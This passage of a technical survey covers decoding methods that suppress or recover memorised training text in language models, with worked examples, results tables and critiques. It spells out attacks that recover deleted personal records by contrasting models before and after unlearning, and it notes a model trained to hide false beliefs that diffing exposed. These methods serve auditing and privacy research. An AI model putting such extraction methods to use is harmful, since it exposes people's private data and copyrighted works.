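| Averaged logits | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

Abad and colleagues report that CP-Fuse reduces exact copying by a factor of more than 25. In their results, the factor is about 21 for code, 25 for abstracts and 48 for stories. On stories, CP-Fuse copies hardly more than a model that never saw them.

CP-Fuse's output was about as good as the original models'. It solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, compared with 43% for one of the overfitted models. MemFree solved 32%, partly because changing a single character can break a program. In one case, MemFree changed the variable "s" to "S", which didn't exist. Stories scored a low 2.17 out of 5 for fluency both with and without CP-Fuse.

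CP-Fuse depends on a clean split of the training data, with, for example, every copy of *The Hobbit* in one half and every copy of Harry Potter in the other. But famous passages also appear in reviews, collections of quotations and on pirate sites. If both models have memorised a passage, their scores stay balanced while the output reproduces it. Abad and colleagues leave open how well the method works when some text appears in both halves. CP-Fuse also needs two capable models trained for the purpose, so a developer can't apply it to a single model that has already trained on all the data.

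### TokenSwap

Another option is to use a model too small to have memorised much. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, note that models with fewer than 100 million parameters, such as DistilGPT-2, recite almost nothing. These models write poorly, but they predict common grammatical words well. TokenSwap therefore uses the small model only for a list of 110 such words, including "the", "of", "was" and "because":

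1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. For every token that isn't on the list, the software keeps the target model's probability.
3. For the listed words, it uses the small model's probabilities, scaled so that their total equals the total the target model gave those words.

Suppose the target model has memorised "she lifted the lantern" and the text so far is "she lifted". The target gives "the" a probability of 0.94, and "her" and "a" 0.03 each. The small model gives the three words 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, a total of 0.80. Scaling these probabilities up to match the target's total of 1.00 gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This keeps the target's total probability for grammatical words but divides it among them in the small model's proportions.

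This disrupts memorised passages because English prose is full of grammatical words, and an exact copy must include every one of them. If 20 of a passage's 50 tokens are on the list and each drops to a probability of 0.5, the chance of sampling the whole passage is at most about one in a million. Once a different word is sampled, the target model may go on to write something else or, as with MemFree, return to the passage after a small change.

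Prashant and colleagues prove that the chance of a memorised sequence of l tokens still being extractable is at most

e^(−γ(1 − β)l)

where γ is the fraction of tokens in typical text that are on the list, and β is the average share of the listed words' probability that goes to the likeliest of them. With γ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the bound for 50 tokens is about 0.0003. The argument treats each listed word as an independent chance to leave the passage, and it requires the small model not to have memorised the text.

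After Llama 3.2 3B was fine-tuned on 2,000 stories for 50 passes, TokenSwap cut the share of stories the model recited exactly from 83% to 0.1%. For maths abstracts, the share fell from 94% to 1.8%. Near-copying fell too, with the average ROUGE score on the abstracts dropping from 0.98 to 0.38. On Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which had memorised text during ordinary training, verbatim copying fell about tenfold.

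TokenSwap needs no training and no access to weights. It also doesn't need the models to share a vocabulary, because most tokenisers treat common words alike. But its word list only works for English prose. It can't affect text that contains none of the listed words, such as a list of names, and Prashant and colleagues say that code may need a different list. They add that small models can also memorise text that appears very often in training data.

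### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, developed by He and colleagues, uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it doesn't require a clean split or rely on the safe model being small. Vyas and colleagues had suggested this option under the name "golden dataset". As the safe model, He and colleagues trained TinyComma 1.8B on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of such text. They gave it the same tokeniser as Llama 3.1 so that the software could combine the two models token by token.

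The safe model is far weaker than the target, so the method stays as close to the target as the budget allows:

minimise KL(p ‖ target) subject to KL(p ‖ safe) ≤ K

Solving this over all possible texts would take far too much computation, so He and colleagues solve it separately for each token, with a smaller budget for each step.

The standard way to handle such a limit is to add it to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown number λ. Setting the derivative to zero then gives, for every token,

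log(p / target) + λ × log(p / safe) = constant

which rearranges to

p ∝ target^(1/(1 + λ)) × safe^(λ/(1 + λ))

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. If w stands for λ/(1 + λ), the same result in logits is

adjusted logit = target logit + w × (safe logit − target logit)

In the general formula, the safe model is q, the target model is also p, and w is the steering strength. The operator sets the budget instead of w, and the software searches for the smallest w that keeps the step within that budget. If the target's own distribution is already within the budget, w is 0 and the output is unchanged. If no budget is left, w is 1 and the token comes from the safe model.

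In the lantern example, suppose the safe model gives "lantern", "lamp" and "candle" the probabilities 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48.

| Budget for this step (nats) | w | lantern | lamp | candle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3.2 or more | 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Anchored Decoding intervenes strongly only where the two models disagree, whereas DExperts and ULD apply the same steering strength to every token. He et al. found that this disagreement is greatest on copyrighted prompts.

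### How the budget is spent

At each step, the distribution actually used has some KL divergence from the safe model's. The divergence of the whole output equals the expected sum of these per-step divergences. If they can never add up to more than K, the output satisfies near access-freeness with a bound of K, using the KL measure.

The operator sets an average rate of k nats per token, and the total, K, is k times the maximum length. At 3 nats per token and 200 tokens, K is 600 nats. The strength of the guarantee for a particular book depends on how low a probability the safe model assigns to its text.

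A fixed limit of k at every step would be wasteful, because the two models agree on most tokens and those steps cost almost nothing. Anchored Decoding carries the unspent part forward:

budget for step t = max(0, t × k − charges so far − prefix debt)

Suppose k is 1.5, the prefix debt is zero and the first ten tokens use 0.1 nats each. The budget for the eleventh token is then 16.5 − 1, or 15.5 nats. With that budget, the model can output a rare name or an unusual fact that the safe model would never produce. The budget also covers the 3.2 nats that "lantern" needs, so the model could still output a memorised phrase after a stretch of ordinary text.

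He and colleagues found that copying tends to start near the beginning of a continuation, before much budget has built up. Carrying the budget forward balanced copying and quality better than either a fixed limit or making the whole budget available from the start.

The prefix debt makes the early steps even stricter when the prompt itself looks memorised. For each prompt token, the software computes the log of the ratio of the target model's probability to the safe model's. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result from the budget. If those values are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the debt is 7 nats. With the budget growing by 1.5 nats per token, it stays at zero for the first four steps, so those tokens come entirely from the safe model. The fifth step has a budget of at most 0.5 nats.

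Averaging over every token in the prompt worked less well than using only the largest values, because a few very large differences are better evidence of memorisation than many small ones. Changing how many of the largest values were used made little difference. Leaving out the debt gave slightly worse results.

He et al. also tested a version based on maximum divergence, which limits each token's probability to e^(budget) times its probability under the safe model. This gives a worst-case guarantee instead of an average one. For the same amount of copying, the output was more fluent but less accurate.

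### Models with different tokenisers

Many safe models have their own tokenisers, so their logits don't cover the same tokens as the target's. One is Comma 7B, which is stronger than TinyComma and was also trained on openly licensed text. He and colleagues avoid the mismatch by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a byte has only 256 possible values.

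A tool called ByteSampler converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. The probability of "l", for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens that fit the text so far and continue it with "l". The conversion is exact, so each model's distribution over texts stays the same. Anchored Decoding then combines the two byte distributions with the same formula and the same kind of budget.

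An English token is about four bytes long, so a budget of 3 nats per byte allows roughly 12 nats per token. The same value of k is therefore a much looser limit when it applies per byte than per token. He and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with Comma 7B as the safe model. The output was new text at 2 nats per byte but repeated several lines of the book almost word for word at 3 nats per byte.

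The byte version is also slower, taking about 1.5 times as long as the target model alone. When it computes the prefix debt for every byte of the prompt, the output starts after about 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for the target model. Without the prefix debt, the output starts after about 0.19 seconds.

### Results on sixteen novels

The main test uses excerpts from 16 novels in CopyBench, a benchmark for copying. The novels are all under copyright in the United States, and language models have probably memorised parts of them. He and colleagues paired each of three target models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two safe models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 could be combined token by token, so the other five pairs were combined byte by byte.

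Six measures compare each continuation with the original. Two count how often the ROUGE score exceeds 0.4, using different versions of ROUGE. Two give the longest shared run of words and of characters. One adds up all the shared runs of at least six words, and one estimates how many three-word sequences the texts have in common. For each measure, He and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the target model and the safe model a method closes:

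share closed = (target's score − method's score) / (target's score − safe model's score)

and average the six results. They use the safe model as the standard because any fluent English text will share some short phrases with a novel.

Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supports. For fluency, another language model rates the continuations of the novels from 1 to 5. These are the results for TinyComma 1.8B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the share of the gap calculated from the paper's scores on the six measures:

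| Method | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| Safe model alone | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 3 | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 1.5 | over 99% | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| TokenSwap | 93% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| R-CAD, α = 1 | 86% | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| MemFree, n = 3 | 90% | 0.37 | 3.18 |
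| CP-Fuse | 97% | 0.20 | 3.21 |

Anchored Decoding can close more of the gap than the "up to 75%" stated in its abstract. He and colleagues chose 75% as the threshold for high protection, then reported each method's best quality among the settings that reach it. For Anchored Decoding, that setting is k = 5. The other methods in the table suppress more copying than this, so part of their loss of quality could come from the stronger protection. But with k = 3, Anchored Decoding closes about as much of the gap as TokenSwap and still produces better text. At that setting, the longest run of words shared with the novel averages 2.2, compared with 10.7 for the target model and 1.7 for the safe model.

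The comparison is unfair to CP-Fuse, which is meant for two models of similar quality trained on separate data. Here it combined a 70B model with a much weaker 1.8B one, and its balancing rule pulled the output toward the weaker model. MemFree reached the threshold only with n set to 3, which blocks so many ordinary phrases that the quality of the text drops.

Anchored Decoding also had the best factuality and fluency at the 75% threshold for the other five pairs. Those results are less informative for Qwen and Llama 4 Scout, which copied so little to begin with that closing most of the gap prevents few copies. On the looser of the two ROUGE tests, 27% of Llama 3.1's continuations counted as copies when it generated token by token, compared with 5% of Qwen's and 3% of Llama 4 Scout's.

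Anchored Decoding, run token by token, takes about 1.1 times as long as the target model alone. The safe model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic, and the rest of the delay comes from moving and combining the logits. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap, which run the same two models, take about 1.3 times as long as the target model alone.

The combined system can perform well even when the safe model is weak. With k = 1.5, it solved 48.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 50.6% for Llama 3.1 70B alone and 1.8% for TinyComma alone. The budget, including the unused part carried over from easy steps, is evidently large enough for most of the tokens that TinyComma wouldn't have predicted.

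The main drawback is the loss of rare facts. If the target model knows something the safe model doesn't, their distributions differ just as they do on a memorised passage, and the method treats both cases the same way. Asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the system called her American when k was 0.1 or 0.5, and gave the correct nationality only when k was 1 or higher. In the biography test, factual accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as k rose, and more slowly for obscure ones. He and colleagues found that a stronger safe model reduces this loss.

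The method also depends on the safe model's training data containing only text that its licences cover. An openly licensed blog may quote a novel, and a model trained on that blog may memorise the quotation. If both models have memorised the same passage, they assign similar probabilities to its tokens, so the charges are close to zero and the output can include the passage without using up the budget.

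## Amplifying the difference between two models to recover memorised text

Reversing the sign of a logit difference that suppresses memorised text brings the text out instead, and some researchers think this is the best use of the difference. Bringing the text out lets an auditor find out what a model has memorised without access to its training data, and lets a developer measure how much an attacker could extract.

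### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Many models in use are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, the base model. For auditors who can run both, Brzozowski and colleagues developed Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which computes for every token

log adjusted probability = (1 + β) × log P(fine-tuned) − β × log P(base) + constant

The steering strength β is 1 by default, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. In the general formula, the fine-tuned model is both the target and p, the base model is q, and α is −β.

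Setting β = 1 multiplies each token's probability under the fine-tuned model by the ratio of that probability to the token's probability under the base model. Suppose the text so far is "The". The fine-tuned model gives "first" a probability of 0.10 and "FDA" 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.0005. "First" then scores 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and "FDA" scores 0.02 × 40 = 0.80, so "FDA" goes from one fifth as likely as "first" to eight times as likely.

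CDD starts from five prompts with almost no content: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It". An auditor can use these without guessing the topic first, as they would have to do to ask a real question. After a near-empty prompt, the base model spreads its probability over a huge range of continuations, so the changes from fine-tuning can determine what text is generated. Brzozowski and colleagues also leave out the markers that chat models use to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. With those markers, a model tends to produce a helpful reply instead of text like its training documents.

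The software draws ten samples of up to 300 tokens from each prompt, or 50 outputs per model. To avoid nonsense, it excludes tokens whose probability is below one tenth of the fine-tuned model's highest token probability.

### The test on implanted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false statements about five topics. In one set of documents, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 12–0 in favour of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In another, Kansas voters approved an amendment against abortion rights by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. The other sets cover cake baking (with the oven at 450°F and butter straight from the freezer), Roman concrete that absorbs methane, and a programming comment that makes reviewers skip code. The tests used four models,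 with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, for a total of 20 pairs of model and topic.

A language model read the 50 outputs for each pair and described what the fine-tuning data contained. A separate grader then scored the description three times on a scale from 1 to 5. Naming only the general topic earns a 2. A score of 4 requires two to four specific facts, such as names or numbers, and a 5 requires at least five.

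CDD's mean score was 4 or higher on 16 of the 20 pairs. The comparison method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), averaged 2.42. ADL needs access to a model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. It averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and uses the result to find revealing tokens and steer the output. For the smallest Gemma model, trained on the FDA documents, ADL identified medical and regulatory text. CDD also recovered the drug's name, the 12–0 vote and the invented trial results. On models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, CDD took 17 seconds on average and ADL took 48 minutes.

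Brzozowski and colleagues count 19 wins over ADL in 20 pairs, but their own scores show 18, because the two methods tie on Roman concrete with Qwen3 1.7B. The result also depends on which model writes the description. When they replaced the Qwen model that wrote it with GPT-OSS 120B, all 20 pairs reached a score of 4.

They call the recovery verbatim, but the grader checks only for specific facts. A high score means the names and numbers are correct, but the sentences around them may be new. So the test mostly measures what Kirchenbauer and colleagues call factual memorisation, and gives little evidence of how much of a training document CDD could reproduce word for word.

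### How much the contrast contributes

Three of the four pairs that scored below 4 involve the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Without the contrast, its mean score over the five topics fell to 1.82. Brzozowski and colleagues conclude that a large model's broad general knowledge hides the fine-tuning until the contrast amplifies it. Their full results suggest that the plausibility threshold is responsible for much of the fall:

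| Model | β | No threshold | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.89 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 3.13 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 4.36 | 4.11 | 1.44 |

Qwen3 32B scored 3.13 with neither the contrast nor the threshold, which is already above ADL's average. Adding the contrast with β = 2, still without the threshold, raised the score to 4.36. That gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the 2.3 points the same change brings with the threshold at 0.1.

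A threshold usually does little harm when the aim is to bring text out, because a memorised token tends to be among the most probable. But after a near-empty prompt, there are hundreds of possible openings, and those that lead to the fine-tuned content can easily have less than a tenth of the top token's probability. The threshold removes them before the contrast can raise their probability. The small Gemma model still needs the threshold, because a strong contrast promotes nonsense without it. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which setting suits it and might have to try several.

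### What kinds of fine-tuning it can read

CDD also worked on ordinary datasets. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four collections of reasoning problems, such as questions about cause and effect or the order of events. When the training data contained only answers, CDD scored 5 on all four, while ADL scored 1 or 2. CDD recovered the question templates and some of the made-up words in them. When the data also contained worked reasoning, CDD scored between 3 and 5, because the descriptions often missed that the reasoning was there.

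In nearly all of these tests, the fine-tuning data covered a single subject. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data makes its subject harder to detect and ADL less effective. CDD's main tests include no such mixtures, though mixtures are closer to how companies train models.

An auditor may also lack the exact version of the model that the fine-tuning started from. This seems not to matter much for ADL. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained models from before chat training, and found no significant drop in performance. It is less clear whether CDD would work as well, because amplifying every difference from a pretrained model would also amplify the effects of chat training.

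### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

CDD kept producing an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez in its outputs for all five topics. She appeared variously as a cake-baking researcher, the chair of an FDA committee, a chief technology officer, a political scientist and a chemist who studies ancient materials. She is not mentioned in any of the facts that the researchers set out to implant. Claude Sonnet, the model that wrote the synthetic documents, had invented the name and used it repeatedly.

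Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents to see how often the name occurs:

| Topic | Training documents with the name | CDD outputs with the name |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For four of the topics, the name is common in both places. This is good evidence that CDD can detect accidental features of the training data that nobody had thought to look for. In six of the 20 descriptions, the language model that read the outputs identified the training documents as synthetic, typically because one person appeared as an expert in unrelated fields.

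Only one in 200 of the cake documents contains the name, yet it turned up in about half of the outputs. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generator, or a later step that rewrote the documents, added the name in places their search didn't cover, but they can't check this with the public files. Until someone explains the mismatch, an auditor shouldn't use the frequency of a name in CDD's outputs to estimate its frequency in the training data.

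In a companion paper, two members of the team report that names of such invented experts also appear outside these models, as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research archive.

### Amplifying rare behaviour

The same arithmetic can bring out behaviour as well as text. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with β = 0.3 raised that to once in 30. They warn that amplification helps to find a rare behaviour but exaggerates how common it is. The same is true of memorised text, so a passage that CDD recovers may never appear in normal use. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer,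 Evertz and Holz (2026) try to correct for this by reversing the effect of safety fine-tuning until failures are common enough to count, then extrapolating back to the unamplified model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining runs both models on unrelated web pages, without generating any text, and lists the tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most often. They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and hide, 52 false beliefs about AI reward models, such as that these give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The list contained "chocolate", and its tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

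### Comparing a model before and after exact unlearning

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even exact unlearning, which means retraining without the forget set, can expose the deleted text. Suppose a company releases a model, then retrains it without one person's records at their request and releases the new version. The two versions differ only because of the deleted records and the randomness of training, so amplifying the difference between them can help recover those records.

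The attack tries to reconstruct r, the distribution of next tokens in the forget set. Wu and colleagues imagine training the new model on the forget set until it turns back into the old one, and assume that this moves its predictions part of the way toward r:

P(old) ∝ P(new)^(1 − λ) × r^λ

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training. Taking logs gives

log P(old) = (1 − λ) × log P(new) + λ × log r + constant

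and solving for log r gives

log r = log P(new) + w × (log P(old) − log P(new)) + constant, where w = 1/λ

This is CDD's formula with β = w − 1, where the old model replaces the fine-tuned one and the new model replaces the base. Setting w to 2 therefore amplifies the difference by the same amount as CDD's default.

For example, suppose the old model assigns a probability of 0.35 to the next word of a patient's record and 0.40 to a more ordinary word. Greedy decoding picks the ordinary word, so the output departs from the record. The new model assigns the two words 0.10 and 0.50. With w = 2, the correct word scores 0.35²/0.10 = 1.23 and the ordinary one 0.40²/0.50 = 0.32, so the attack picks the correct word.

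Wu and colleagues also use a plausibility threshold, which they set at 0.00001 of the old model's top probability. This is 10,000 times looser than CDD's threshold. Thresholds up to 0.001 also helped, but setting the threshold too high interfered with the attack.

### How much text the comparison recovers

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on each of several datasets to produce the old models. To produce the new models, they fine-tuned the pretrained models again without 10% of the data. The attacker knows the first half of each passage, or the question for TOFU, and tries to generate the rest with greedy decoding. The table shows how often the output contained every word of the original ending in the right order, which the paper counts as an exact match.

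| Dataset | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

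Another test used 1,000 invented medical records written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit, and recovered 14% of the deleted records in full from the old model alone, 21% from the two versions together, and none from the new model alone.

On MUSE, having both versions more than doubled exact recovery from Phi-1.5 but raised it by only 14% for Llama 2 7B, which had already memorised far more of the articles. The attack's advantage also shrank when Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 for more passes. One reason is that the comparison can only help where the old model's first choice is wrong, and a model that has memorised a passage well makes few wrong choices.

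The derivation points to the same result. More training on the forget set brings λ closer to 1, so w also approaches 1. At w = 1, the two log P(new) terms cancel and the formula returns the old model's predictions. The best values of w fit this pattern. They were 2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama 2 7B, and lower after more passes. Wu and colleagues found these values by checking the output against the deleted text, which a real attacker couldn't do. But the values they chose on MUSE also improved recovery on the other datasets, so a rough guess may be enough.

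### Why access to both versions matters

The attack needs both the old and new models. Someone with only the new model recovers almost nothing, so retraining does protect the text from people who never had the old one. The old model alone, however, accounts for nearly half of what the attack recovers from Phi-1.5 on MUSE, and most of what it recovers from Llama 2 7B. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* states in the abstract of its published version that it studies settings where both models' logits are exposed.

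This is realistic with openly released models, because a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It is harder with a model behind a company's interface. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have saved the old model's logits from an earlier attempt, but those logits would apply only to the exact text that the attacker submitted or generated then. As soon as the comparison led to a different token, the attacker would need new predictions from the old model, which the company would have withdrawn by then.

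The suppression methods would have the same weakness. If Divergence Decoding matched the retrained model perfectly, an attacker who could see both the adjusted logits and the target model's original logits could make the same comparison. An operator who releases the adjusted output therefore has good reason to keep the original logits private.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences:

- **Adding unrelated data to the retraining.** The idea is to make the two versions differ in other ways too. Even with ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text, recovery dropped only slightly and stayed well above what the old model gave away alone.
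- **Adding random noise to the training updates.** Enough noise brought recovery down to about the level of the old model alone, but the new model was then barely better on the retained data than one with no fine-tuning at all.

An auditor can also detect deletion without reconstructing the text. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports an auditing test that identifies, with very high confidence, which texts a model has unlearned.

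### Membership decoding

An attacker without an earlier version of the model can compare it with a much smaller model instead. Chen and Shokri (2026) do this in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* to recover passages that a model has nearly memorised, where greedy decoding picks the wrong token at one or two points.

They count the errors with a measure called k/n-correction. The model predicts each of the last n tokens of a training passage, always given the correct text before it, and k is the number of tokens for which its first choice is wrong. A passage with k = 0 can be extracted by greedy decoding. In their example, Alice's ID number is 123 456 789. Given the first six digits, the model continues with 666, but once the first of those digits is corrected to 7, it gets the 8 and 9 right, so k is 1.

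Membership decoding tries to make that correction automatically. At each step, it takes the target model's 20 most probable tokens and gives each one the score

score = P(target) / (0.75 × P(reference) + 0.25)

The reference model is a small one that has probably not memorised the passage. Chen and Shokri's denominator estimates the token's average probability across models that trained on the passage and models that didn't. A model that didn't train on it would give the token P(reference), and for one that did, they take the midpoint between P(reference) and 1, or 0.5 × P(reference) + 0.5. The denominator is the average of these two values.

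Suppose the target model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.45 and the correct 7 a probability of 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.30 and 0.05. The 6 scores 0.45/0.475 = 0.95 and the 7 scores 0.40/0.2875 = 1.39, so the method outputs the 7.

Ranking tokens by the plain ratio P(target)/P(reference) is equivalent to subtracting the reference model's logits from the target model's. Chen and Shokri found that this recovered almost nothing, even from passages that greedy decoding reproduces perfectly. It has the flaw that Li and colleagues found in contrastive decoding, where a very unlikely token can get the highest score. Adding 0.25 to the denominator prevents this, because the reference model can then raise one token's score relative to another's by at most a factor of four. But this also means that membership decoding can't recover the right token if the target model gives it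 less than a quarter of the top token's probability.

### How many partly memorised passages it recovers

The main test used seven kinds of text from the Pile, with 1,000 passages of each kind, and looked at the last ten tokens. The reference model was Pythia 70M. It had trained on the same text as the targets, so the method relies on small models memorising little, as TokenSwap does. These are the averages for Pythia 6.9B:

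| Errors under greedy decoding | Share of passages | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by membership decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| k = 1 | 8.2% | 0% | 9.1% |
| k = 2 | 10.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

A single greedy attempt always misses the passages in the lower two rows, so any recovery shows that the standard test for extraction understates the risk. But the rates are low, and the method also fails to recover about one in eight of the passages that greedy decoding gets right. Going by these averages, it loses more passages than it gains, and an attacker would do better to run both methods and compare the results. Drawing ten random samples, or using a search that follows four continuations at once, took more computation than membership decoding and didn't do significantly better.

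The length of the ending made little difference. On Pythia 2.8B, the method recovered 6.6% of the ten-token endings with one error and 6.0% of the 50-token ones. The kind of text mattered more. On Pythia 6.9B, recovery of endings with one error ranged from 2.5% for biomedical papers to 20% for general web text. It was 12% for computer code, where more than 40% of the passages were already fully extractable.

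Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of passages with at least one error as partially memorised. That label is too generous, because it includes passages where the model gets most of the ten tokens wrong, and any competent model will guess some tokens of ordinary English correctly. They didn't run the same count on text outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues' tests show that a model can sometimes correctly complete even a full ten-token ending it never trained on. The fall in the average k as models get larger has the same problem, since larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen.

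Companies can limit this kind of attack by restricting what their interfaces return. When the correct token wasn't Pythia 6.9B's first choice, it was among the top 20 in 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the kind of text. An attacker who sees only the top 20 can't recover the remaining tokens, and showing fewer protects more passages. CDD doesn't work through such an interface because it needs the complete logits of both models.

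## What a divergence budget guarantees about a protected text

Anchored Decoding provably keeps the output distribution for a whole response within K nats of the safe model's. A novelist would want to know how likely the system is to reproduce a particular passage of their novel. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that, at typical settings, the K-nat budget implies nothing about that probability.

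### The surprisal threshold

The result depends on S, the passage's surprisal under the safe model. A budget of K nats excludes nothing about a passage whose surprisal is K or less. The proof is short:

1. Imagine a system that always outputs the passage. It gives the passage a probability of 1, while the safe model gives it e^(−S).
2. KL divergence is an average log ratio, and this system has only one output to average over, so its divergence is log(1/e^(−S)), which equals S.
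3. If K is at least S, the system is within budget, so the budget can't rule it out.
4. If K is less than S, the system is over budget, so the passage's probability must be below 1.

If the passage is only part of a longer response, the system can generate the rest as the safe model would, without adding any divergence. Maximum divergence gives the same threshold, because S is also the largest log ratio. Vijayavallabh proves that the threshold is the same for every measure in the Rényi family, which includes both measures.

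Below the threshold, the choice of measure matters a great deal. Let a be the probability that the system outputs the passage. The grouping argument behind Cong and colleagues' bound then gives

a × log(a / e^(−S)) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − e^(−S))) ≤ K

For a long passage, the left side is close to a × S, so a can be as high as about K/S. With a budget of half the surprisal, the system could recite the passage on about half of its attempts and behave exactly like the safe model on the rest. A budget on maximum divergence doesn't allow this averaging, so a can be at most e^(K − S).

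Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of 758 passages from the sixteen CopyBench novels under TinyComma 1.8B, the safe model that He and colleagues trained. The median was 3.2 nats per token, or a probability of about 4% per token. The median surprisal of a 50-token window was 159.8 nats, with the true preceding text in the prompt. The table compares this figure with the budget for a 200-token response.

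| k (nats per token) | Budget K (nats) | K ÷ surprisal of the window | Highest probability the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 600 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 12.5 | 1 |

With maximum divergence, a budget of 100 nats would limit the window's probability to about 10⁻²⁶.

A budget of 3 nats per token can still allow copying from a novel with a surprisal of 3.2 nats per token, because the budget covers the whole response. In a 200-token response, a 50-token window can use all 600 nats. Even if the copied text filled all 200 tokens, its surprisal would be about 640 nats and the budget would still allow it with a probability of 0.94. Longer passages are no safer, because the budget and the surprisal grow together.

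For a 200-token response, the budget guarantees nothing about the median 50-token window once k reaches about 0.8. The threshold is 0.16 for 10-token windows and 1.6 for 100-token windows. He and colleagues tested eleven values of k from 0.1 to 20, and only 0.1 and 0.5 guarantee anything about the median 50-token window. Near-copies are even harder to exclude, because the safe model is more likely to produce a passage or a close variant of it than the exact passage alone, so the surprisal is lower.

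At k = 3, the budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 passages. On BookMIA, a larger collection covering 100 books, it exceeded the surprisal of all but 65 of the 9,870 passages. Vijayavallabh recommends that developers publish k divided by the protected text's surprisal per token, because a rights holder can't determine from k alone whether the guarantee covers a book.

Vyas and colleagues' minimum rule for combining two models has a similar problem. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out that the rule's budget can become too large to be meaningful even when the two models differ substantially on only a few tokens. In the CP-Fuse example, the models give a memorised token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The total variation distance is 0.96, so the budget for this one token is −ln(0.04), or 3.2 nats. That is enough to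 raise the token's probability from 0.02 to 0.50, as the minimum rule does.

### When copying begins

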